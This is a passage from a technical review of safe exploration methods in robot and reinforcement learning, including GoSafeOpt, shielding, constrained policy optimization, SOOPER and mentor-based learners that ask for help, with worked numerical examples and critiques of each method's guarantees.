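During global search, GoSafeOpt compares the arm's current state with the stored ones. It lets the new controller continue as long as some stored state satisfies

ℓ ≥ L × (distance to the stored state + Ξ),

where ℓ is the safety margin of the fallback stored there, L is the maximum slope and Ξ is the furthest the arm can move between two measurements. Suppose the margin is 10 cm, the slope is 2 and Ξ is 1 cm. The arm may then stray up to 4 cm from the stored state. If it could move 4 cm between measurements, it could stray only 1 cm.

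Including Ξ ensures that the switch always comes in time, because if the rule is satisfied at one measurement, the fallback will still have enough margin at the next, even if the arm moves as far as it can in the worst direction. This depends on Ξ being right for every controller the robot might try. Sukhija and colleagues suggest, as one option, estimating Ξ from experiments with the initial safe controller. But that controller may barely move the robot, and the experiments would then be little help in estimating how far an aggressive controller could move the arm in a hundredth of a second.

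The team tested GoSafeOpt on a real seven-jointed arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never hit the wall, and at least once the fallback turned it away as it approached. By the rule of three, 150 trials without a collision give a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the collision rate, if the trials can be treated as independent. The evidence for the fallback is weaker, because many of the trials ran controllers that were already certified.

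GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. In two directions it chose settings 20% stronger than the manufacturer's, the maximum allowed. The team could not show that this controller lay in a separate safe region, so the experiment is better evidence for the benefit of searching widely than for the ability to cross an unsafe gap. In a simulated task that did have a separate safe region, SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started, while GoSafeOpt found the other and came very close to the best possible controller.

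About 0.1% of the trials in that simulation (roughly 4 in 4,000) were unsafe. All of the failures happened during the ordinary safe search, while the arm was running controllers that the algorithm had certified. Both GoSafe and GoSafeOpt monitor for danger and keep a fallback ready only while running an uncertified controller. If an error in the confidence bounds leads them to certify an unsafe controller, nothing intervenes when it runs. Keeping the fallback on all the time would be an obvious precaution, although it might interrupt some good runs.

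Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the method's assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the algorithm's settings and then fine-tuned most of them in careful experiments on the arm. The safety of the search therefore depends partly on the quality of the simulator.

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Engineers usually design walking controllers with a simplified model of the robot, then adjust them by hand to suit the real machine. The team extended the algorithm to account for the robot's gait and used it to tune controllers for two gaits directly on the robot, without a safety failure.

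### Checking every action

GoSafe tests one fixed controller at a time, but a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour constantly. Such a learner is better suited to a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the learner takes it and substitutes the fallback's action if the check fails.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that starts with a simple fallback controller and a core region where that controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The shield allows an action if the fallback could then return the machine to the core region within a set number of steps without breaking a constraint on the way. It predicts this using a Gaussian process model of how the machine moves, built from experience. The learner practices mostly inside the model, where mistakes do no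 harm.

The user sets an allowed chance of error for each step, and these chances add up. At 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 90%, although the actual chance may be much higher. By the end of training, the shielded learner was safe in all ten simulated tasks.

However, the learner sometimes broke the constraints before the model had become accurate. The formal guarantee begins only once the model is well calibrated, so the shield is least reliable early in training. On a real machine, someone would have to collect enough data for the model with the fallback in control before letting the learner act. The learner's own policy was still unsafe at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on permanently.

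One of the ten tasks was a simulated hopping robot with an 11-dimensional state. The shield overrode the learner at every step, so the robot stayed safe but explored nothing. The fallback could recover from so few states that no action by the learner passed the check. The robot scored 1,000, exactly the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, which suggests that it never hopped forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that robots like this may need richer or learned fallbacks.

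Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a shield that combines several fallbacks and uses reinforcement learning to train an additional one to enlarge the region the shield can protect. A larger region gives the main learner more room to explore. They report no safety violations during training, but they demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, which is much easier to rescue than a hopping robot.

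### Letting the robot crash

GoSafe's precautions make sense only if crashes cause serious damage or take a long time to recover from. In the pendulum experiment, GoSafe needed at least 9 to 15 extra trials for each of the comparison method's failures. If recovering from a fall takes less time than those trials, letting the pole fall is the faster way to learn. Baumann and colleagues point out that the same failures would have severely damaged a fragile robot.

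Crashes can also supply information that a careful search would miss. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, taught a lightweight four-legged robot to jump. Higher jumps need more current, but too much current causes a voltage drop that shuts down the motors, and the robot lands badly. The algorithm was not given this limit in advance, so it estimated the limit from the pattern of crashes and successes. It treated each crash as evidence that the current had been too high, even though a crashed jump gave no measurement.

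The robot crashed 10 times in 50 trials. Its best jump raised its body to 0.78 m, compared with 0.65 m after extensive manual tuning. The body starts at 0.25 m, so it rose about a third farther than with manual tuning. The jump used about 104 amps, which was below the estimated limit of 112, but a cautious limit of 100 would have ruled it out. After the experiment, engineers can build the estimated limit into the robot's safety system.

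That method discouraged crashes but did not limit their number. The excursion search algorithm by Marco and colleagues works to a budget of failures. Before each trial, it sets a minimum probability that the trial will be safe. This minimum falls gradually towards 1% as long as no trial fails, and rises after a failure. It rises more when fewer failures remain in the budget. Suppose the minimum is 10%, a trial has just failed and 90 trials are left. The minimum then rises to about 18% if nine failures remain, but to 99% if only one remains.

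When the required probability of safety is 50% or lower, the algorithm weighs safety against other considerations, which lets it jump to distant regions. Above 50%, the requirement becomes a firm condition. In simulation, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials, the algorithm found a better controller for balancing a pole on a cart than two rival methods did. With a real cart, someone would have to reset it after each failure.

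The algorithm can exceed its failure budget, because after spending it, the algorithm keeps running trials that have at least a 99% probability of avoiding failure. Fifty more trials at exactly 99% would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one further failure. If another crash would be unacceptable, the search has to stop when the budget runs out. *Violation-aware contextual Bayesian optimization for controller performance optimization with unmodeled constraints* applies a similar budget to machines whose surroundings change, so that a setting that was acceptable in the morning may break a constraint in the afternoon.

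A crash is acceptable with these methods when the possible harm is small and has a known limit, and the people who would bear it have agreed to the risk. The machine must also return to its earlier condition. If every fall loosens a joint slightly, later trials test a different robot, and the damage may not show until the joint breaks. The jumping robot met these conditions well enough, since it was light and its motors shut themselves down. A full-sized walking robot in a room with people does not meet them, because its first fall could land on someone.

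## Simulated robots and a race car: learning under a limit on total harm

Counting failures makes sense when each trial clearly succeeds or fails. But a robot crossing a cluttered room might brush against one box and hit another harder without clearly failing. Researchers usually handle such cases by giving harm its own score, called the *cost*, and limiting the total.

The standard mathematical model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step of an episode, the learner receives a reward r and incurs a cost c. It has to find the policy that

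maximizes E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E means the average over many episodes and d is the cost budget.

Designers could instead subtract points from the reward for each collision, but a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for any number of collisions. A limit on total harm applies however large the reward is. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) add in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that using two separate scores is often more convenient than designing a single reward to produce the right behaviour.

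The budget normally resets with each episode, so a car with a budget of 15 units per episode is allowed up to 1,125 units of harm over 75 episodes.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the budget is 10. All three policies in this table meet it.

| What the policy costs | Average cost | Episodes above 10 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 0 or 20, equally often | 10 | 50% | 20 |
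| 0 in 99 episodes out of 100, 1,000 in the other | 10 | 1% | 200 |

If a cost of 1 represents a scratch and a cost of 1,000 represents a wrecked robot, the third policy wrecks a robot every hundred episodes and still stays within the limit.

A limit on individual episodes might require that no more than 5% of them cause total harm above 10. This is a *value-at-risk* constraint, a term from finance. It excludes the second policy but allows the third, because it restricts only how often episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. Limiting the average harm across the worst 5% of episodes (the *conditional value at risk*) excludes the third policy too.

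Rare overruns are hard to measure, though. If 1% of episodes go over the limit, a batch of 100 contains about one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by λ or more with a probability of at most σ² / (σ² + λ²). A policy with a mean cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore goes over a limit of 10 in at most 4 / (4 + 36), or 10%, of episodes. Lowering that bound to 5% with the same mean would require a standard deviation of about 1.4. The paper's algorithm was the only one tested that reliably met its limit in all three simulated environments, although no individual update is guaranteed to meet it.

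The strictest kind of constraint applies at every step, like the rover's slope limit. Murali and colleagues argue that a guarantee on the average is not enough when a single violation can cause damage. A very small budget can approximate a per-step limit. If each violation counts as 1 toward a budget of 0.01, at most 1% of episodes can contain a violation, but these small chances add up over many episodes. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ATACOM, a framework that converts whatever action the learner picks into one that respects the constraints. This requires knowledge of how the machine moves, which a learner often doesn't have at the start.

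Many methods also discount later harm, multiplying the harm at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start.

The definition also doesn't limit harm during learning. A learner that does 40 units of harm in each of 1,000 training episodes and then settles at 10 has solved the problem as written. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general as the requirement that every policy used during learning be safe, as well as the final one.

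### Why Lagrangian methods overspend

*Lagrangian methods* put a price λ on harm. The learner maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

and after each batch of episodes the program adjusts the price by η × (average cost − d), never letting it fall below zero. The number η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the limit d is 10 units of harm per episode, the step size η is 0.01 and the penalty per unit of harm starts at 0. The learner initially has no reason to avoid harm. If it causes 40 units per episode, the penalty rises by 0.3 after each batch. If the learner gains from harmful behavior until the penalty reaches 3, it exceeds the limit for ten batches in a row. Harm might then drop to 4 units per episode, so the penalty falls by 0.06 per batch until the learner gains from harmful behavior again. Harm can swing above and below the limit in this way for a long time.

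Lagrangian methods raise the penalty weight only after the learner has exceeded the harm limit, so they find the right weight by breaking the constraint. A high starting weight delays the problem, but the weight then falls for as long as the learner stays under the limit. Tangri and Calliess note that these methods give no bound on violations during training. Some newer work, such as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), tries to provide one.

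### Smaller steps: Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep total harm within the limit after every update. Nobody knows how much harm a new policy will cause until it runs, so CPO estimates it from data collected under the old policy, assuming that the new policy will encounter the same situations equally often. This assumption is nearly true if the two policies behave almost identically, so CPO considers only policies within a distance δ of the old one, measured by how much their action probabilities differ. Among those whose estimated harm is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

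The estimate gets worse as the policies diverge. A robot that learns to corner faster also reaches the next obstacle faster, and the old data contain few examples of that. Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost of the new policy can exceed the budget by at most

√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the most that using the new policy for one step could change the expected future cost from any state.

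With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 140. If each step's cost is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem adds no information for these values. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never breaks the constraint, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice and proposed CPO as an approximation. The proofs also leave out the error from estimating costs with limited data.

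CPO enforced its limits in its developers' simulations of walking robots, but harder tests gave a different result. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. Its 18 main tasks combined three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. In one job, the robot drives to a goal, and its harm total rises whenever it hits a vase or enters a hazard zone. The limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

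Ordinary algorithms that ignored harm earned high rewards but went far over the limit. Lagrangian methods ended up close to the limit but earned much lower rewards. CPO was worse than the Lagrangian methods at staying within the limit, which was surprising because its designers had built it to do so at every update. The benchmark also measured average harm over the whole of training, so it counted the earlier collisions of methods that became safe only at the end.

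### SOOPER: spending the budget while keeping enough for the fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on total harm with a fallback policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which is safe but slow and serves as the fallback. A second policy learns to do better and controls the machine as long as switching to the fallback would still keep total harm within the limit.

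Before each action, SOOPER adds two numbers:

- the cost so far in this episode
- a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback to the end

If the sum is below d, the new policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts.

For example, suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 10, and the robot has used 6. If the forecast for the proposed action is 3, the sum is 9 and the robot may take the action. If the forecast is 5, the sum is 11 and the fallback acts instead.

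The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the forecast of 5 is made up of 2 units of predicted harm and 3 of penalty. If more data halves the penalty, the forecast falls to 3.5 and the sum to 9.5, so SOOPER now allows the same action in the same situation. The confirmed safe set grows this way without the program having to list its members.

The safety proof is by induction. At the start, the fallback can complete the episode within the budget. The new policy may act only if the fallback could still do so afterwards, so this remains true at every step. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now the allowed chance of error), the expected total harm stays within the budget in every episode.

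Because the rule tracks the harm that has actually occurred, it can switch to the fallback early after an unlucky start. But it still uses averages for future harm. An action with a 1% chance of causing 300 units of harm has an expected harm of 3, so a robot that has used 6 units of a limit of 10 could take it. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on individual states as future work.

### Practising in a learned model

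SOOPER also uses its real runs to train a model of the machine. The model is a group of neural networks that each predict what will happen next, and SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. As with Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, the new policy trains mainly inside the model. Each real run adds data, and the policy then trains on many simulated runs before the next real one, which greatly reduces the number of real runs needed.

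A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would have triggered the fallback. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point. If the fallback would earn 20 and a different safe route would earn 35, the policy learns to take the other route. When the team removed this feature, the agent kept causing a lot of harm in two simulated tasks, because it got no signal during practice that it was triggering the fallback.

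The policy also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. On their project page, Wendl and colleagues explain that the policies known to be safe at the start probably don't include the best one. A learner that only maximized reward among those policies might never collect the data needed to certify any others.

Using one model for both practice and safety checks is risky. A policy trained inside a model tends to find the places where the model is too favourable. If all the networks make the same mistake there, their predictions won't differ, so the forecast of harm will be too low.

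### The race car

The team first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained each fallback with slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let SOOPER learn with the correct physics. It stayed within the limit on total harm in all five tasks and performed at least as well as any other method that also did so. The harm figures are averages over 128 runs, so they test the limit on average harm but show little about the worst run.

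The team then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car with 60 control steps a second, repeating the training with five random seeds. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and delays in the tracking system and the controls made this harder. The fallback came from a simple physics simulator. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice the fallback's reward, and average harm stayed within the limit throughout. A fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, gave a similar result.

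The car could hit tyres and still stay within the budget. Each hit used up an amount equal to the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, so a hit at half the speed used a quarter as much. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up and chose a budget of 15 to allow minor contact. That is sensible for a small car and tyres, but if the obstacles were people, few would accept a rule that treats four gentle collisions as equivalent to one at twice the speed.

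Five training runs are also a small sample. Even if total harm stayed within the limit in all five, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a run exceeding it would be 45%. The result still shows that the method can work despite real delays and noise, conditions under which many safe-learning algorithms have never been tested.

### Exploring first or along the way

Some of the same researchers earlier designed ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which separates exploration from the task. It begins with a set of safe policies and a model that estimates its own uncertainty. In the first phase, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy should yield the most information about the machine. In the second, it pursues reward. In both phases, it runs a policy only if the expected total harm would stay within the limit under the worst plausible version of the model.

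ActSafe is guaranteed to be safe in every episode and to eventually find a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach. The guarantee of near-optimality may take a very long time to apply, however, because the number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

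ActSafe can also perform arbitrarily poorly during the first phase, because it isn't optimizing for the task. SOOPER explores while doing the task, and its theorem shows that its average shortfall in reward per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. This matters for a machine that has to do useful work while it learns.

On two simple simulated tasks, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without causing any harm. A version that relied on the model's average prediction, without allowing for uncertainty, broke the constraints. Full ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward because it was more cautious. On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe greatly reduced violations compared with earlier methods but did not eliminate them.

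Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws a number of random models that might describe the machine and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced harm budget in all of them. The policy explores only when it would learn too little by pursuing reward alone. In three training runs of 75 episodes each on the race car, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within the budget. In simulation, it also stayed safe and earned more reward than SOOPER and the other safe methods.

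SBSRL's guarantee requires at least one of the random models to be close to the real machine. The number of models that this takes is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B is the complexity bound that users of SafeOpt also struggle to supply, and φ is larger when the match has to be closer. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, one state variable requires 59 models and seven require about 4 billion. The experiments used 30 models on the simple tasks and 5 neural networks on the car. Vignola and colleagues describe the neural-network version as a heuristic that does not inherit the theorems.

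### What has to be in place before learning starts

All three algorithms need a safe starting point. SOOPER's requirement is especially demanding because, from every state, its fallback must cause no more expected harm than the best safe policy would. A fallback that drives slowly may be safe from the starting line but fail to prevent a collision if it takes over at full speed just in front of a tyre. In simulation, SOOPER stayed safe even when random disturbances shifted its commands by up to a quarter of their maximum, but only with fallbacks that were cautious enough.

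The uncertainty estimates must also be calibrated, meaning that the real machine's behavior falls within the model's plausible range. Even then, the theorem's safety margin would be hard to use. For a car with seven state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and a prior variance of at most 1, SOOPER's formula multiplies uncertainty by about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 at one step would add about 7 to the forecast, so with a budget of 10 the fallback would be in control nearly all the time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues chose the penalty weight themselves. Raising it made violations less likely but reduced reward, the same compromise SafeOpt's users make when they choose β.

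Like the shield's model, these neural networks need data before anyone can trust their estimates. In the Safety Gym experiments, ActSafe spent its first 200,000 steps gathering data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. These steps produced less than 5% of all the data, and As and colleagues compare them to an initial period under supervision. Unsafe behaviour in a simulation does no real damage, but on a real machine the harm from this period would have to count towards the total. The SBSRL team avoided the problem by collecting the car's first data with a policy already known to be safe.

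SOOPER's switching rule also depends on measuring harm as it occurs. The race car's tracking system could measure harm from collisions as it occurred, but it could not have detected gradual wear in the steering, so that wear would not have counted toward the limit.

All three algorithms assume that the machine can be reset after each episode. For the race car, this meant returning it to a starting position and restoring its full budget. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without such resets as an open problem.

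## Worlds with irreversible mistakes: proofs about when a learner must ask for help

Unlike the race car, which returned to its starting line after every episode, a surgical robot can't restart an operation that has gone wrong. A *trap* is a state from which no action leads back, like the craters that Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover could enter but not leave. In a world with traps, a learner without help cannot explore enough to be sure of finding the best policy without risking entering a trap. Much of the theory therefore includes a *mentor*, a person or policy that knows how to act safely and that the learner can ask for help, with some penalty for asking.

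### How fast exploration has to fade

Suppose every exploratory step is fatal, and from step 2 on the learner explores at step k with probability 1/k. Its chance of surviving to step n is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

After 1,000 steps, that is 0.1%. The chance of exploring at any one step becomes tiny, but these chances add up without limit.

If the probability is 1/k² instead, the chance of surviving to step n is (n + 1)/(2n), which stays above one half. But the exploration probabilities then add up to only about 0.64 over an infinite lifetime, so the learner hardly explores. No schedule avoids this problem, because when every exploratory step is fatal, a learner can have a lasting chance of survival only if its exploration probabilities have a finite sum.

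Real exploration is rarely so deadly. If only 1% of exploratory steps were fatal, a learner on the 1/k schedule would have an 87% chance of surviving a million steps. Its chance of survival would still approach zero, but would take about 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. No machine will run for that long, so a theorem about the limit may not describe the risk a real machine faces.

### Why a learner that must find the best policy tries everything

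*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually act optimally. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it is, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. (A weaker version requires this only on average over time.) An agent stuck in a trap meets this definition, because none of its remaining options would earn more reward.

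To meet even this lenient standard, an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent has jumped off a ledge three times, hurt itself each time and decided never to jump again. There is a computable world that matches its experience so far but in which a fourth jump brings maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumps again, it can't tell that world from its own and would miss the reward there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of jumps. The agent must therefore keep repeating every computable course of action in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

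If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with any real power over its surroundings would normally have some way to destroy itself. The proof assumes the true world doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent receiving that would have no reason to explore.

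An agent can avoid this result by pursuing a weaker goal. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that B will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that B will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so an agent that maximizes expected reward stops exploring, and it will never discover the change if B starts giving rewards at step 150.

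Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and of the mentor's policy. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

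The team tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

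Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it is not exploring, it can still enter a trap by acting on a mistaken belief. This would not violate the theorem, which compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from wherever Mentee is now, even if that is inside the trap.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a stricter standard that compares the learner's whole run with the best policy from the start. A two-world example shows why a learner needs help to meet it. In one world, action A gives a reward of 1 per day, while action B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no basis for choosing, and either first action is ruinous in one of the worlds. A break-even calculation can show whether the gamble is worthwhile on average, but without help no algorithm can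 guarantee a good result in both worlds.

Kosoy's learner can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise choose poorly.

The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the learner delegates the action to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable, so it delegates less and less.

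This learner can eventually perform far better than its advisor, with an average reward that approaches the best possible. When the planning horizon is 16 times longer, the number of delegations roughly doubles and the total lost reward grows about eightfold.

However, the guarantee becomes useful only over very long horizons. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, four possible actions, an advisor with a 10% chance of taking the best one, and recoverable errors that each lose about one step's reward. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound allows the learner to lose all its reward unless the horizon exceeds about 60 million steps. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice.

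### Making the chance of catastrophe the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between cases. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product

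μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The learner's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the learner's product. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per round approach zero. An added risk of 1/√T per round over T rounds would meet that standard, but with 10,000 rounds that is a 1% risk in each round, which makes a catastrophe almost certain.

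The learner never observes the payoffs, since a patient's survival doesn't reveal how great the danger was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If the mentor recommended an action for input x′, taking that action for input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with what the mentor would do for x, by at most L × (distance between x and x′).

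### Why this is impossible in general

Even with that assumption, no algorithm succeeds in every world. If the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls to zero, its chance of catastrophe approaches 100% in some worlds, even though the mentor never causes a catastrophe there.

To see why, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. If L is 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

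Suppose the learner faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections get no answer. It guesses wrong about half the time in those sections, taking about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The learner fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. The positive result therefore requires a mentor whose policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class. The usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in a class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, the class of policies of the form "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than c" has VC dimension 1, because no policy in it recommends a biopsy for the smaller of two spots but not the larger.

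A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs don't cluster too tightly. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, it can cause mistakes indefinitely by presenting spots with sizes closer and closer to c. The theorem then requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes such an adversary can force. The biopsy rule's Littlestone dimension is infinite if sizes can vary continuously.

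### Deciding when to ask

The algorithm combines a default policy with a familiarity check. It learns the default policy by asking the mentor at random moments and giving more weight to candidate policies that match the answers. In each round, the default policy proposes an action. The learner takes it only if the mentor has recommended the same action for an input within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the input with the answer.

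*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe an input. Suppose a program will assess 100 X-rays using only the size of a spot in millimeters. Then T is 100, n is 1 and ε is 0.1. The mentor has already recommended monitoring a 3.0 mm spot and ordering a biopsy of a 6.0 mm spot.

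| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest case with that answer | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 mm | Monitor | 3.0 mm | 0.05 | Act |
| 3.05 mm | Biopsy | 6.0 mm | 2.95 | Ask |
| 4.50 mm | Biopsy | 6.0 mm | 1.50 | Ask; the mentor says biopsy |
| 4.55 mm | Biopsy | 4.5 mm | 0.05 | Act |

The first two rows involve the same spot. The proposed action must be one that the mentor chose for a similar input, so a familiar input alone is not enough.

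If L is 0.2 per millimeter, an action that passes the check adds at most 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, to the mentor's risk. If the default policy disagrees with the mentor in five such cases, the total added risk is at most 10 points. In the proof, too, learning the default policy limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each one can add. Longer runs need a stricter check, so with 10,000 X-rays the threshold would fall to 0.01 mm.

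The program asks the learning questions in addition to these. In a run of only 100 rounds, it also asks at random about 32% of the time.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding traps

A robot that never moves may avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. The 2025 paper therefore also requires the learner to earn reward, in a world with traps, unlimited states and no resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn on a separate run from the same start. If the learner falls into a trap on the first day, this comparison includes the reward it loses on every later day, whereas Mentee's guarantee would not count the fall.

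The algorithm from the catastrophe problem needs no changes. Plaut and colleagues proved that its lost reward is at most T + 1 times its total added risk of catastrophe. Roughly, each departure from the mentor's behavior might lead to a worse state, where the algorithm can lose at most the reward from all the remaining steps. The added risk approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too.

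That may take a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Features n | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With 100 features, the learner would hardly ever stop asking. The rate is slow because the learner starts with no knowledge and must cover the whole space with the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded cases could improve the rate considerably, but they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

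### What the proofs ask of the mentor and the learner

Low regret means only that the learner is nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so does a learner with no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

The mentor only needs to know a safe action and does not have to recognize every dangerous one. But like a robot's fallback, it may have to take over when it is already too late to recover.

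The mentor must also answer before the learner has to act. The race car took 60 control steps a second, which would leave a human mentor 17 milliseconds to reply. In these models, the mentor's policy also never changes, so the thousandth answer is as careful as the first. Human mentors may not be that consistent, since people can become less careful when they face a long series of approval prompts in software.

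The familiarity check depends on a good measure of distance. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, spots of 2.98 mm and 3.02 mm are close in size but need different treatment. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. This is true, but either someone would have to know about the jump in danger to write that description, or the program would have to discover it. They acknowledge that the proof in effect assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

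### Learning with nobody to ask

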